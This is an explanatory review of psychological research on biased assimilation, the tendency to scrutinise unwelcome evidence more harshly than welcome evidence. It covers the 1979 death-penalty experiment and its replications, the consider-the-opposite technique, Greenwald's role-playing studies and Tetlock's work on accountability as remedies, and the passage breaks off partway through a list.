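# Reducing unequal scrutiny of evidence: accountability, considering the opposite and results-blind review

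## What unequal scrutiny is and how it is measured

Unequal scrutiny means checking evidence more severely when its conclusion is unwelcome, that is, when it disagrees with what the reviewer believes or wants. It matters most where one person's judgement of a piece of research settles what happens to it next, as when a journal referee recommends rejection, a regulator sends a trial back for more analysis, or an engineer at an AI company reads a safety evaluation (a test of whether an AI system has a dangerous ability or tendency) in the week before release. Reviewers can bias the outcome without being dishonest. Almost every study has weaknesses, so a reviewer who looks hard for them only in unwelcome results will accept a set of findings that leans towards what he or she already believes or wants.

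Psychologists usually treat unequal scrutiny as one of several related biases. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), a pooled analysis of experiments on liberals and conservatives, describes how people seek out information that favours their own political side, remember it selectively, and evaluate it by a softer standard. Ditto et al. call selective evaluation the most typical of these biases, citing a 1979 experiment that later researchers have repeated, extended and disputed.

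### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and invited back 48 whose views were firm and consistent. Half supported the death penalty and believed that it deters murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it does. Each student then read about two studies the experimenters had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies also differed in method, with one comparing murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty and the other comparing neighbouring states with and without it.

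Across sessions, the experimenters paired each method with each conclusion, so the two studies can count as equally good. If students preferred before-and-after comparisons, that would help the pro-deterrence finding in some sessions and hurt it in others.

Each student first read a card giving only the result of one study and rated how far it had changed their opinion. They then read a longer card with the method and some criticisms of it. On scales from −8 to 8, they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was as evidence. They wrote a short explanation and rated the change in their opinion again, then repeated the procedure with the other study.

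In 2014 two political scientists repeated the procedure online with 118 people, using the same wording. These 118 were one group in a larger experiment reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018), and the paper's online appendix lists their ratings beside the original ones. The mean ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study were as follows.

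| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence | Rating gap (welcome minus unwelcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters (24) | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1979, opponents (24) | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2014, supporters (50) | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| 2014, opponents (68) | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

The last column gives the rating gap, which is the difference between the quality ratings that people give to equally good studies with opposite results. For the 1979 supporters it is 1.5 − (−1.6) = 3.1 points, about a fifth of the scale. For the opponents it is −0.3 − (−2.1) = 1.8 points. The opponents rated both studies below zero, but they rated the unwelcome one lower. Ratings of how convincing the studies were gave similar gaps, 3.2 and 2.2 in 1979 and 4.10 and 2.22 in 2014.

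Simple algebra can separate the readers' leanings from any real difference between the studies. Let *m* be how much better both camps find the pro-deterrence study, apart from their leanings, and *b* be how much each camp favours its own side, assuming that both lean equally. Supporters then prefer the pro-deterrence study by *m* + *b* = 3.1 and opponents by *m* − *b* = −1.8, so *b* = 2.45 and *m* = 0.65. In the 2014 figures, *b* is about 3.0 and *m* is about 0.2. In both samples, the readers' leanings explain most of the difference in ratings.

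Biased assimilation is the tendency to rate evidence that agrees with one's view as better than equally good evidence against it. The finding is robust. It appeared in Stanford classrooms, where participants used paper forms, and again thirty-five years later in an online labour market, where they used on-screen sliders. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found it to be substantial when people read essays on two controversial issues.

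In a reversed-result test, each reviewer is randomly assigned one of two versions of a report that are identical except for their opposite findings. Any difference in average ratings must then come from the direction of the result or from chance. This measures the gap more cleanly than asking each reader to judge two rival studies, since a reader who sees both may guess the experiment's purpose. Guess and Coppock wrote suitable material for a separate experiment on gun control. Their two texts describe the same fictitious authors, the same 50 states and the same scorecard of gun laws. The texts and their charts differ only in whether states with stricter laws had lower or higher levels of gun accidents, assaults, homicides and suicides. Guess and Coppock used the pair to track opinions about gun control, but reviewers could rate either version for quality just as easily.

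### Biased ratings without polarised beliefs

Lord and colleagues' experiment became famous for their second conclusion, that the same mixed evidence seemed to have driven supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart. After reading the two studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

In the 1979 study, both camps reported moving in the direction of the evidence after reading a short card that gave only the result. The pro-deterrence result shifted supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 towards the death penalty, and the opposite result shifted them by 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. People reported moving against an unwelcome result only after reading a longer card that described the study's method and criticisms of it. Opponents then said the pro-deterrence study had left them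 0.9 points more hostile to the death penalty. Students apparently needed something to criticise before they could treat a result as support for the opposite view. In the 2014 replication, however, the camps reported moving apart as soon as they had read the results alone, so the evidence for this delay comes only from the 48 students in the 1979 study.

Critics have attacked the claim of polarisation on two grounds. One is that the students estimated how much their own opinion had changed, instead of stating it before and after so that the experimenter could calculate the difference. Miller and colleagues found polarisation in the changes that people reported, but Guess and Coppock write that no replication which measured the change directly had found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do actually shift from a moderate to a more extreme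 position after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock themselves raise the other objection, which concerns the study's design. Every student in 1979 read one study on each side. There was no control group of randomly chosen students who read something else, so there is no way to tell how the evidence affected opinions. A student who reported feeling more certain after an hour of thinking about the death penalty might have reported the same after reading two favourable studies or an unrelated text.

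Guess and Coppock therefore gave people with clear views on the death penalty one of six randomly chosen pairs of reports. The pairs ranged from two reports that found no deterrence, through mixed and inconclusive combinations, to two that found deterrence. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects the published article without changing its conclusions, gives the number of participants as 686. After reading the reports, people rated how certain they were that capital punishment reduces crime, on a scale from 1 to 7. The estimates imply that going from two unfavourable reports to two favourable ones raised that belief by about one point among both supporters and opponents. Both groups changed their belief more in response to an unwelcome report than a welcome one. A report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points and one in favour raised it by 0.12, while opponents'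 belief fell by 0.20 and rose by 0.31. People who are already near one end of the scale have less room to move further towards it, which may explain part of this.

Opinions about the death penalty itself shifted less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents over the same range, and only the supporters' response to unfavourable reports was clearly different from zero. Across three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, 23 of 24 estimated effects ran in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that they cannot rule out a few individuals moving against the evidence while the average moves with it. Their death-penalty experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it compares only different doses of evidence.

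The rating gap replicates, but polarised beliefs do not follow from it. A person can rate a study as badly done and still shift a little towards its conclusion, and Guess and Coppock remark that the 1979 measure of "assimilation" captures only the low rating. This is reassuring for ordinary citizens but less so in formal review, where the reviewer's private belief may not matter and the rating determines whether a paper is published or a finding goes forward.

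### What readers do with an unwelcome argument

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed an explanation for the rating gap. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the conclusion fits those beliefs, the reader more or less accepts the argument at face value. If it clashes, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine the argument and uses what they find in the final judgement. This search takes time and yields mostly objections, so the model predicts longer reading times and more opposing thoughts, as well as lower ratings, for arguments whose conclusions clash with the reader's beliefs.

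To test them, Edwards and Smith asked University of Michigan undergraduates for their views on 45 topics. Four to six weeks later, 54 of these students judged 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. One, for example, was that the death penalty should stay because executing a murderer ensures that he or she commits no further crime. Edwards and Smith stressed that the task was to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not the reader agreed with it. A computer timed the reading. Afterwards the students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions.

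On five of the seven issues, students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent significantly longer reading them. On the same five issues, students who opposed a conclusion wrote down more objections to it than students who favoured it did. The two exceptions were the execution of offenders under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which were also the issues students said they knew least about. Students with moderate views leaned the same way as those with extreme views on all 14 arguments, though for most the tendency was too weak to be significant.

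A second experiment examined the role of emotion by giving 85 moderately knowledgeable Brown University students a single argument against the death penalty. Students who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Those who disagreed and felt strongly rated the argument weakest and listed the most objections. They were also more likely to repeat the same objection in different words.

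Both the lists and the reading times are imperfect measures of scrutiny. Students wrote the lists after giving their ratings, so the lists show what they could produce against a conclusion, not necessarily what they thought while judging it. Reading times are closer to the moment of judgement, but people may read familiar arguments faster, and arguments for their own side are likely to be more familiar. Edwards and Smith respond that strong feeling widened the difference in reading time in their second experiment, but they ran that experiment on paper and did not time the reading. The evidence that people raise more objections to unwelcome arguments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spend longer reading them.

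A conclusion can also be unwelcome without contradicting anything the reader believes. Edwards and Smith describe a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which a test gave some participants reason to think they lacked an enzyme and so had a higher risk of pancreatic disease. These participants were more likely than the others to challenge the test's accuracy. Presumably they did not want to be ill, since they had no theory about enzymes to defend.

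### When doubt is reasonable

A rating gap does not by itself prove that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose that a reviewer has good grounds for being 90 per cent confident that the death penalty does not deter murder, and knows that seven in ten studies of a certain type are sound. A sound study gives the true answer, and an unsound one gives either answer with equal chance. If such a study reports no deterrence, the probability that it is sound rises from 70 to 81 per cent (0.63 out of 0.78). If it reports deterrence, the probability falls to 32 per cent (0.07 out of 0.22). The reviewer has followed the rules of probability and still trusts one study far more than the other, though their descriptions differ only in the result. This reasoning justifies a rating gap only when the possible flaws are hidden and the reviewer's belief rests on earlier evidence rather than wishes. A visible flaw,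 such as a comparison of only ten pairs of states, is equally serious whichever result the study reports. The reasoning also does not justify using a belief to discount a study and then counting the discounted study as new support for the belief.

### Three remedies and four outcomes

Remedies for unequal scrutiny differ in what they change. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone else, changes the motive to take care. Consider-the-opposite, an instruction that psychologists tested in 1984, changes what reviewers think about by asking them to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way, or to look for reasons why a conclusion may be wrong. Results-blind review changes what reviewers see, because they judge a study's question and methods while the results are hidden or do not yet exist, as happens at journals that offer registered reports.

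Edwards and Smith's sequence suggests why the three methods may not be interchangeable. In their account, a reader starts searching for faults after noticing that a conclusion clashes with a belief. Hiding the result removes the clash, so nothing sets off a one-sided search. Considering the opposite leaves the result visible and asks the reader to search welcome findings for faults as well. Accountability also leaves the result visible and lets reviewers decide how to reason about it, but gives them a stronger reason to avoid careless judgements. If a reviewer sincerely sees more faults in the unwelcome study, having to explain the verdict may only lead them to write a better list of those faults.

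Whether a remedy works also depends on what the researchers measured, and studies in this field measure four different things. One is the rating gap, the most direct measure of unequal treatment. However, some gap may be reasonable, and a gap of zero doesn't guarantee useful reviews, since a reviewer who gives every study the lowest mark also has no gap.

Time and effort are easier to record, in minutes spent or comments written. An increase in either reduces unequal scrutiny only if most of it goes to the evidence that was getting less. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on a welcome report and twenty on an unwelcome one. If a new rule adds ten minutes to each, the reviewer is more thorough, but the ten-minute difference remains. If all the extra time goes to the unwelcome report, the difference grows.

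Some psychologists instead score how complex people's thinking is. They ask people to write down their reasoning, then grade how far it recognises more than one side of a question and relates the sides to each other. A person can write a balanced page and still give a higher rating to the study whose findings they prefer, so researchers also need those ratings to judge whether a gain in complexity came with less bias.

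Accuracy is whether a judgement is correct, so measuring it requires a case with a right answer. The invented studies of 1979 have no right answer, because nobody can say what score a comparison of neighbouring states deserves on a scale from −8 to 8. Researchers can supply one by planting a known error in a report and counting the reviewers who catch it. Overall accuracy can improve without reducing the asymmetry, if reviewers catch more errors both in reports they like and in reports they dislike. When both versions of a reversed-result test contain the same error, the experimenter can compare how many reviewers find it in each. Reasonable doubt cannot explain a difference, because the error is visible in both versions.

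## Experiments that told people to consider the opposite

The instruction to consider the opposite comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Lord and Lepper had helped to run the 1979 death-penalty experiment and wanted a way to correct the bias it had shown. The three argued that several errors of social judgement occur because people fail to consider possibilities at odds with what they currently believe or perceive, a failure they said Francis Bacon was the first to notice. If so, getting people to consider those possibilities should reduce the errors.

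### The 1984 experiments

Lord and colleagues tested this on 150 participants in two experiments with the same design. One was about biased assimilation and used new evidence on social issues. The other was about how people check their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a person who suspects that a new colleague is an extrovert may ask only about parties and friends. Almost anyone can answer such questions with a story or two, so the suspicion seems to be confirmed whether or not it is correct.

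The experimenters prompted people to consider the opposite, either by explicitly telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they asked other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than asking for fairness did.

A reader who applies the strategy to a study of the death penalty asks whether the same comparison of neighbouring states would have seemed as careful, or as careless, if it had found the opposite. This is a reversed-result test done in the imagination. Only the experiment on social issues bears directly on the rating gap. The personality experiment is about which evidence people look for, so it shows that the prompt also works earlier, before they have any evidence to rate.

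### Why asking for fairness did less

Lord and colleagues describe the request for fairness as the more "demand-laden" of the two prompts, meaning that it gives participants a stronger hint about how the experimenters want them to behave, and participants often try to comply. If the prompts worked only through such hints, the request for fairness should have had the larger effect. It had the smaller one, so the prompt to consider the opposite probably changed how people handled the evidence, and not just how keen they were to appear impartial.

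Edwards and Smith also asked their students to be impartial, but the students still rated unwelcome arguments as weaker. Because every student received this request, there was no group without it for comparison, and it may still have helped a little.

One possible reason is that people do not think the request applies to them. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross discuss how differently people perceive bias in themselves and in others. A reader who sees bias mainly in other people can agree with a request to be fair and then carry on as before.

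A request to be fair also doesn't tell readers what to do. Suppose a reader searches an unwelcome study for flaws and finds three. Because the flaws are real, the low rating seems fair to the reader, and the request doesn't prompt an equally thorough search of the welcome study. Considering the opposite gives the reader a specific question to ask about each study, including the one that seemed fine.

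### Students who expected to argue the other side

Fifteen years earlier, *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) had found a similar effect without telling anyone to imagine a different result. Greenwald wanted to explain why people who argue for a position they reject often move towards it. He suspected that merely agreeing to argue for a position makes people respond more favourably to anything that supports it.

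Students at Ohio State University first marked which had more merit, a general college education in the liberal arts tradition or a specialised one that prepares students for a career. A booklet then arbitrarily assigned each of them a side to support in an essay, so about half had to prepare to argue against their own view. They then spent fifteen minutes judging short statements from both sides. One was that students who try a variety of courses can better decide which field suits them. Another was that without early specialisation the average student could never fit into the specialised jobs of the future. The experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay.

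Greenwald first ran this experiment with 66 students, whom he asked to consider how relevant each statement was to their essay. He worried that this wording had produced the result, since students might have accepted a statement because they could use it, or might have guessed what he was looking for. In the main experiment he told 50 new students to judge each statement on its objective merits, whether or not it supported their assigned side. They classed a statement as valid if they thought anyone forming an intelligent opinion should take it into account.

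This time there were ten statements, five for each side. Greenwald scored a judgement +1 if it favoured specialised education, either by accepting an argument for it or by rejecting one against it, and −1 if it favoured general education. A total of 4 means that seven of the ten judgements favoured specialised education, and a total of 0 means an even split. He later gave the same task to a control group of 48 students without mentioning an essay.

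| What the students expected | Mean score of those who favoured specialised education | Mean score of those who favoured general education | Distance between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To defend their own side (27) | 4.08 | −3.87 | 7.95 |
| No essay (48) | 2.00 | −3.44 | 5.44 |
| To argue the other side (23) | 1.70 | 0.00 | 1.70 |

Students who expected to argue the other side accepted nearly equal numbers of arguments from both sides, and the remaining distance of 1.70 was not statistically different from zero. Those who expected to defend their own view were far apart. This distance is similar to the rating gap, although the students judged arguments, not studies. The two sets of arguments may not have been equally strong, but both camps judged the same statements, so any difference in strength cancels out when comparing the camps.

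The comparison with the control group is the weak point. Greenwald recruited the control students after the main experiment instead of assigning them at random. The fall from 5.44 to 1.70 was significant at p = 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, it would just miss the 0.05 threshold. The evidence for the rise from 5.44 to 7.95 was weaker, and Greenwald did not treat the rise as established.

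### Open minds or offsetting biases

Greenwald concluded that preparing to argue the other side makes people impartial towards new information. His figures also fit a different explanation, in which the students had two biases that happened to offset each other. Let *b* be the pull of a student's own opinion and *a* the pull of the assigned side, and assume that both are equally strong in the two camps. The camps then end up 2(*b* + *a*) apart when students defend their own view, and 2(*b* − *a*) apart when they argue against it, because the pulls then oppose each other. The observed distances were 7.95 and 1.70, which give *b* = 2.4 and *a* = 1.6. Students with no essay to write should feel only the pull of their own opinion and end up 2*b*, or 4.8, apart. The control group was 5.44 apart, which is fairly close.

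In the first experiment, the camps were 12.22 apart when they expected to defend their own views. When they expected to argue the other side, they were 3.39 apart in the reverse direction, with each camp scoring the position it had rejected slightly above its own. The same algebra gives *b* = 2.2 for the pull of the students' own opinions and *a* = 3.9 for the pull of the assignment. The scales differ a little, since the first experiment used twelve statements, but the pull of the students' opinions seems to have been about the same in both experiments. The pull of the assignment was more than twice as strong when the instructions tied the statements to the essay.

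Greenwald's own analysis found no sign that the assignment affected one camp differently from the other, as one would expect if its pull simply adds to a person's existing leaning, though samples this small could easily hide an exception. Preparing to argue the other side could benefit anyone if it opens people's minds, but if it only adds a second bias, the result depends on how closely the two biases cancel out. A reviewer with a strong leaning would remain somewhat biased, one with a mild leaning might end up leaning the other way, and one with no leaning would acquire a bias.

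The assignment also left the students' opinions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 20, the camps ended 5.76 points apart in the control group and 3.05 points apart among students who expected to argue the other side. Greenwald warned that this kind of impartiality may apply only to new information. People who have already learned the objections to an argument may just repeat them, so the effect could disappear on familiar issues, and the death penalty is a very familiar one.

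### Failing to think of alternatives, or not wanting to

Lord and colleagues attributed biased judgement to people not thinking of the alternative. A rival explanation is that people do not want to think of it. On this view, readers stop examining a welcome finding once they find a reason to believe it, which they almost always can. They examine an unwelcome finding for longer because they hope to reject it.

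If people simply fail to think of alternatives, a reminder should be enough, and it should help even when nothing is at stake. If they are avoiding alternatives, they may follow the instruction half-heartedly. For example, a reader could briefly imagine the opposite result, decide that the study would have seemed just as good, and leave the rating unchanged.

The 1984 results favour the first explanation, since a specific prompt did more than an appeal to good intentions. Results from Peter Wason's rule-discovery task favour it too. In this task, the experimenter shows participants a sequence of three numbers that follows a hidden rule, and they propose other sequences to work out the rule. People tend to propose sequences that fit their first guess, which cannot show that the guess is too narrow. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery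 task*, participants trained to think in opposites solved the task significantly more often. Hardly anyone cares which rule governs three numbers, so people's trouble with the task is unlikely to come from wishful thinking.

Edwards and Smith found that people raised more objections when they felt strongly, which favours the second explanation because forgetfulness would not predict it. Greenwald's experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a student who must write an essay is both reminded of the opposing case and given a reason to understand it. He noted that his results concern how opinions change and do not depend on any particular theory of what motivates the change. Perhaps motives determine when people stop looking, and a prompt makes them start again. In that case, the instruction would work best on people who are only mildly attached to a conclusion.

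*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, describes two other mechanisms, neither of which requires people to examine the evidence better. People with two opposing possibilities in mind may split the difference between them. Or thinking of an alternative may make them less certain, so they choose a middling answer.

Either mechanism could shrink the rating gap without improving a review. Suppose a reader rates a welcome study 6 and an unwelcome one −2 on the scale used in 1979, and the instruction moves both ratings halfway towards zero. The ratings become 3 and −1, and the gap falls from 8 points to 4, though the reader has found no new flaw in either study. If the first study was excellent, its new rating is less accurate.

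Averaging two estimates can still help when the question has a numerical answer. When people estimate the date of a historical event, assume they were wrong, think of reasons why and estimate again, the average of the two estimates tends to be more accurate than the first. It is also more accurate than the average of two estimates made without assuming an error. But a review of a study usually ends in a decision and a list of faults, and averaging doesn't help find faults that the reader has missed.

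### Tests on other kinds of judgement

Researchers have tried versions of the instruction on several other biases, including anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor affected experts less after they had listed arguments against it. They proposed that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that looking for reasons why it is inappropriate brings to mind knowledge that doesn't. They also found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which resembles the pattern in Greenwald's data.

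The gains can be small and inconsistent across measures. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a company's supplier after seeing information about its past performance, which served as the anchor. Among those who saw a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered the average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75. The rating for service fell only from 5.30 to 5.09, which could easily be due to chance. Participants who considered the opposite also put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68 per cent instead of 74. The researchers report the effects on cost and future use as statistically significant, but their figures imply one-tailed tests, and neither difference would reach the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Both effects are about a third of a standard deviation.

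It is also hard to tell whether participants changed their minds or simply obeyed. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, researchers gave participants a criminal case and told some to concentrate on the evidence and others on falsification, that is, on what would prove a scenario wrong. They then classified the investigative steps participants proposed. Someone told to think about falsification may propose falsifying steps just to follow the instruction.

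The researchers reply that people told to focus on evidence also proposed more falsifying steps, and vice versa, though the instructions had not asked for this. But agreement between the people classifying the answers was mostly only fair or moderate. The researchers also deliberately did not ask participants in the main study whom they suspected at the start. A pilot study had shown that the case materials made one man look guilty, but without that question it is hard to be sure that the main study's participants had a bias to correct.

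Galinsky, Moskowitz and Skurnik (2000), in *Counterfactuals as Self-Generated Primes*, tested whether considering alternatives in one task carries over to the next. In three experiments, reading scenarios that invite counterfactuals (thoughts about how things might have gone differently) changed how people judged a person in an unrelated task, apparently because they were already considering alternatives. This happened only when the second task offered noticeable alternatives.

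A general warm-up would be easier to use than an instruction for every study. *Overcoming resistance to belief revision and correction of misinformation beliefs* reports an experiment with such a warm-up, which recruited 223 people and kept the 123 who opposed nuclear power. Some listed two ways a war in a story could have ended differently, while the others listed two facts about it. The aim was to see whether the first group would then be more willing to change their beliefs in response to facts favourable to nuclear power. Because the experiment included only opponents, it can show whether they became more receptive, but not whether opponents and supporters came to judge the same evidence alike.

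### How many reasons to ask for

Asking people to consider the opposite can also increase bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one could have predicted it. Thinking of ways the event could have turned out differently is supposed to reduce this bias, but the bias grew when people were asked for many alternatives. They found the alternatives hard to produce, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few, and therefore that the actual outcome had been likely all along.

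The same thing could happen to a reviewer who must list ten reasons why a welcome finding may be wrong. A reviewer who can think of only four may feel more confident in the finding than before. Asking for one or two reasons is safer, because people already find objections to unwelcome findings easily, and a long list would be hardest to fill for the welcome ones, which get too little scrutiny.

It may also help to supply some of the alternatives, as Lord and colleagues did in 1984 with materials that made the opposite more noticeable. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared supplying arguments with asking people to write their own. Participants read about a study and then learned that it was invented. People often keep beliefs based on such a study even after learning this. In one group, the researchers pointed out that the opposite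 hypothesis might be true, gave an example of an argument for it and asked participants to write at least three. In another, they supplied three arguments and asked participants to consider them and think of others. A third group received training to make them aware of the bias, and a control group received nothing. The paper's subtitle describes the awareness training and the supplied arguments as effective, but doesn't mention the exercise of writing one's own arguments, an older technique that the researchers had included for comparison.

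Reading arguments from both sides does not always change people's minds, however. In *Evaluating 'Pros' And 'Cons'* (1998), an experiment at the University of Sussex, 24 students read six arguments for and six against animal experiments, and the same number for and against building a rural supermarket. They wrote down their opinions after reading each list. None of the six students who started with strong views on animal experiments changed their rating, while six of the ten with strong views on the supermarket did. These groups are tiny, and the experiment had no comparison group that read nothing.

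In written comments explaining their position, six students who opposed animal experiments accepted them in at least some cases. Three of the six then gave exactly the same rating as before, including one who had marked −4, near the end of the scale. A prompt to consider the opposite should therefore ask people to reconsider their rating as well as the arguments.

### How well the 1984 result has held up

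Most of these later studies provide little evidence about unequal scrutiny, because they measured estimates, beliefs, opinions or success at a puzzle. The 1984 experiment on social issues examined the rating gap, as did Greenwald's experiments, which used arguments instead of studies. Guess and Coppock (2020) registered the designs of two of their three experiments in advance, but they did not test the instruction to consider the opposite. The claim that considering the opposite reduces the rating gap on disputed evidence therefore still rests mainly on the 1984 experiment.

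A modern replication would be simple to design but would need a large sample. Researchers could run a reversed-result test and give half of the readers of each version the instruction to consider the opposite. The instruction's effect would be the difference between the gap among instructed readers and the gap among the rest. If the instruction halves the gap, its effect is half as large as the original gap, and the standard error is about 1.4 times as large when each group has the same number of readers. Detecting the effect as reliably as the original gap would therefore take eight times as many readers in each group. If 25 readers per version are enough to detect the gap, measuring the instruction's effect would take 200 in each of four groups, or 800 in all. Planting the same error in both versions would also show whether instructed readers find more faults in reports whose results they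 welcome or only give more moderate ratings.

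## Experiments that made people answer for their judgements

Accountability, unlike an instruction to consider the opposite, lets people decide how to examine the evidence, but someone will ask them for their reasons. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators ran many of the best-known experiments on accountability, aiming to explain mixed results. In some studies, people who expected to justify their views thought harder and made fewer errors, while in others they agreed with whoever was listening or became more stubborn.

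### Three ways of coping with an audience

Tetlock's explanation assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. How they respond to having to answer for a judgement depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

If people know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know what it thinks, they have to imagine the objections that different critics might raise and prepare for them, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If they have already taken a position, backing down would look weak, so they concentrate on finding reasons why they were right, which he calls defensive bolstering. For example, Fox and Staw found in 1979 that decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered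 to a sceptical board of directors.

The audience's views should affect how unequally a reviewer scrutinises evidence. Suppose that a reviewer expects to be challenged only for passing a study whose conclusion the audience dislikes, and that the audience favours conclusion A with probability *p*. Passing a weak study that supports A then leads to a challenge with probability 1 − *p*, and passing an equally weak study against A leads to one with probability *p*. A reviewer who has no idea what the audience thinks puts *p* at 0.5 and has the same reason to check both studies. If *p* is 0.9, the reviewer is nine times as likely to be challenged for passing the study against A, and so has more reason to check it. An audience that shares the reviewer's opinion would therefore add to the bias, while one that holds the opposite opinion would counteract it, much as the essay assignment did in Greenwald's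 experiments.

### An experiment with four audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three responses on 325 people. Participants gave their views on racial quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some believed their answers would stay anonymous. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. They either knew nothing about that person's views or knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and half marked their opinions first.

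Two trained scorers graded the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. A writer torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. A writer who explained how the answer depends on whose point of view one takes, and then reached a qualified conclusion, scored 5. The mean scores are below, and higher opinion scores are more liberal.

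| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion (1–7), thoughts first | Opinion (1–7), opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions, those accountable to a liberal gave more liberal opinions and those accountable to a conservative gave more conservative ones. Those who knew nothing about their listener hardly changed their opinions but wrote the most complex thoughts. Among people who marked their opinions first, those who were accountable wrote simpler thoughts than those with no audience.

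The gain in complexity is statistically clear but small. The average of 2.05 is well below 3, the score for someone who plainly recognises two sides. The participants read no studies or arguments, so the experiment measured how they thought about an issue rather than how they judged evidence.

The order of the tasks matters for review. Marking an opinion first made people's thinking simpler when they had an audience, but made no significant difference when they did not. Everyone with an audience knew about it before giving any opinion, so an early warning was not enough to prevent this. A review form that asks for an overall recommendation and then for reasons uses the less favourable order. However, the thoughts people write down after giving an opinion may show how they would defend it, not how they reached it.

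People's opinions shifted towards those of a known audience only when they had time to think first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to agree automatically, whichever task came first. The shift was much smaller once the researchers took the content of people's thoughts into account. They concluded that people had tried to see the issue as their listener did and had adopted some of that view. If so, a reviewer who conforms may do so sincerely, and asking whether they believe the verdict would not reveal the problem.

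### First impressions and the timing of the announcement

In 1983 Tetlock studied the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns first, by having participants read the evidence in a murder case and judge it. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that expecting to justify the judgement eliminated the effect in that study and improved participants' memory of the evidence.

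People processed the evidence with fewer preconceptions only if they knew in advance that they were accountable, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later article by Tetlock. This makes sense if early evidence changes how people interpret what follows. A juror who already thinks the defendant is guilty may take an ambiguous alibi for a lie, and having to give reasons later would not undo that interpretation.

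People tend to assume that an essay expresses its writer's own opinion and to make too little allowance for pressure on the writer to argue that side. Tetlock found in 1985 that accountability also reduced this error.

These experiments concern errors that people make even when they don't care about the answer. Biased assimilation resembles the primacy effect in that an existing belief affects how people interpret new evidence. However, a belief about the death penalty is much older than an impression formed ten minutes earlier, so nobody can tell people that they will be accountable before they form it. A journal or an agency can at most tell reviewers, before they see the study, that they will have to answer for their verdict.

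Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used questions with right answers. They showed participants how real people had responded to 16 items on a personality test and tested how well they could predict responses. Accountable participants predicted more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also thought in more complex ways, and Tetlock and Boettger report that this accounted for both improvements.

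Accountability has not improved accuracy in every experiment. In Ruscio's (2000) study of clinical prediction, with 112 people, it improved the quality of their confidence judgements under some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. Better confidence judgements are still useful, because someone who is less sure of a wrong answer may seek a second opinion.

### The conditions under which accountability helps

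Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to answer to an audience with five characteristics:

- its views are unknown;
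- it is interested in accuracy;
- it is interested in how people reach a judgement, more than in which judgement they reach;
- it is reasonably well informed;
- it has a legitimate reason to ask.

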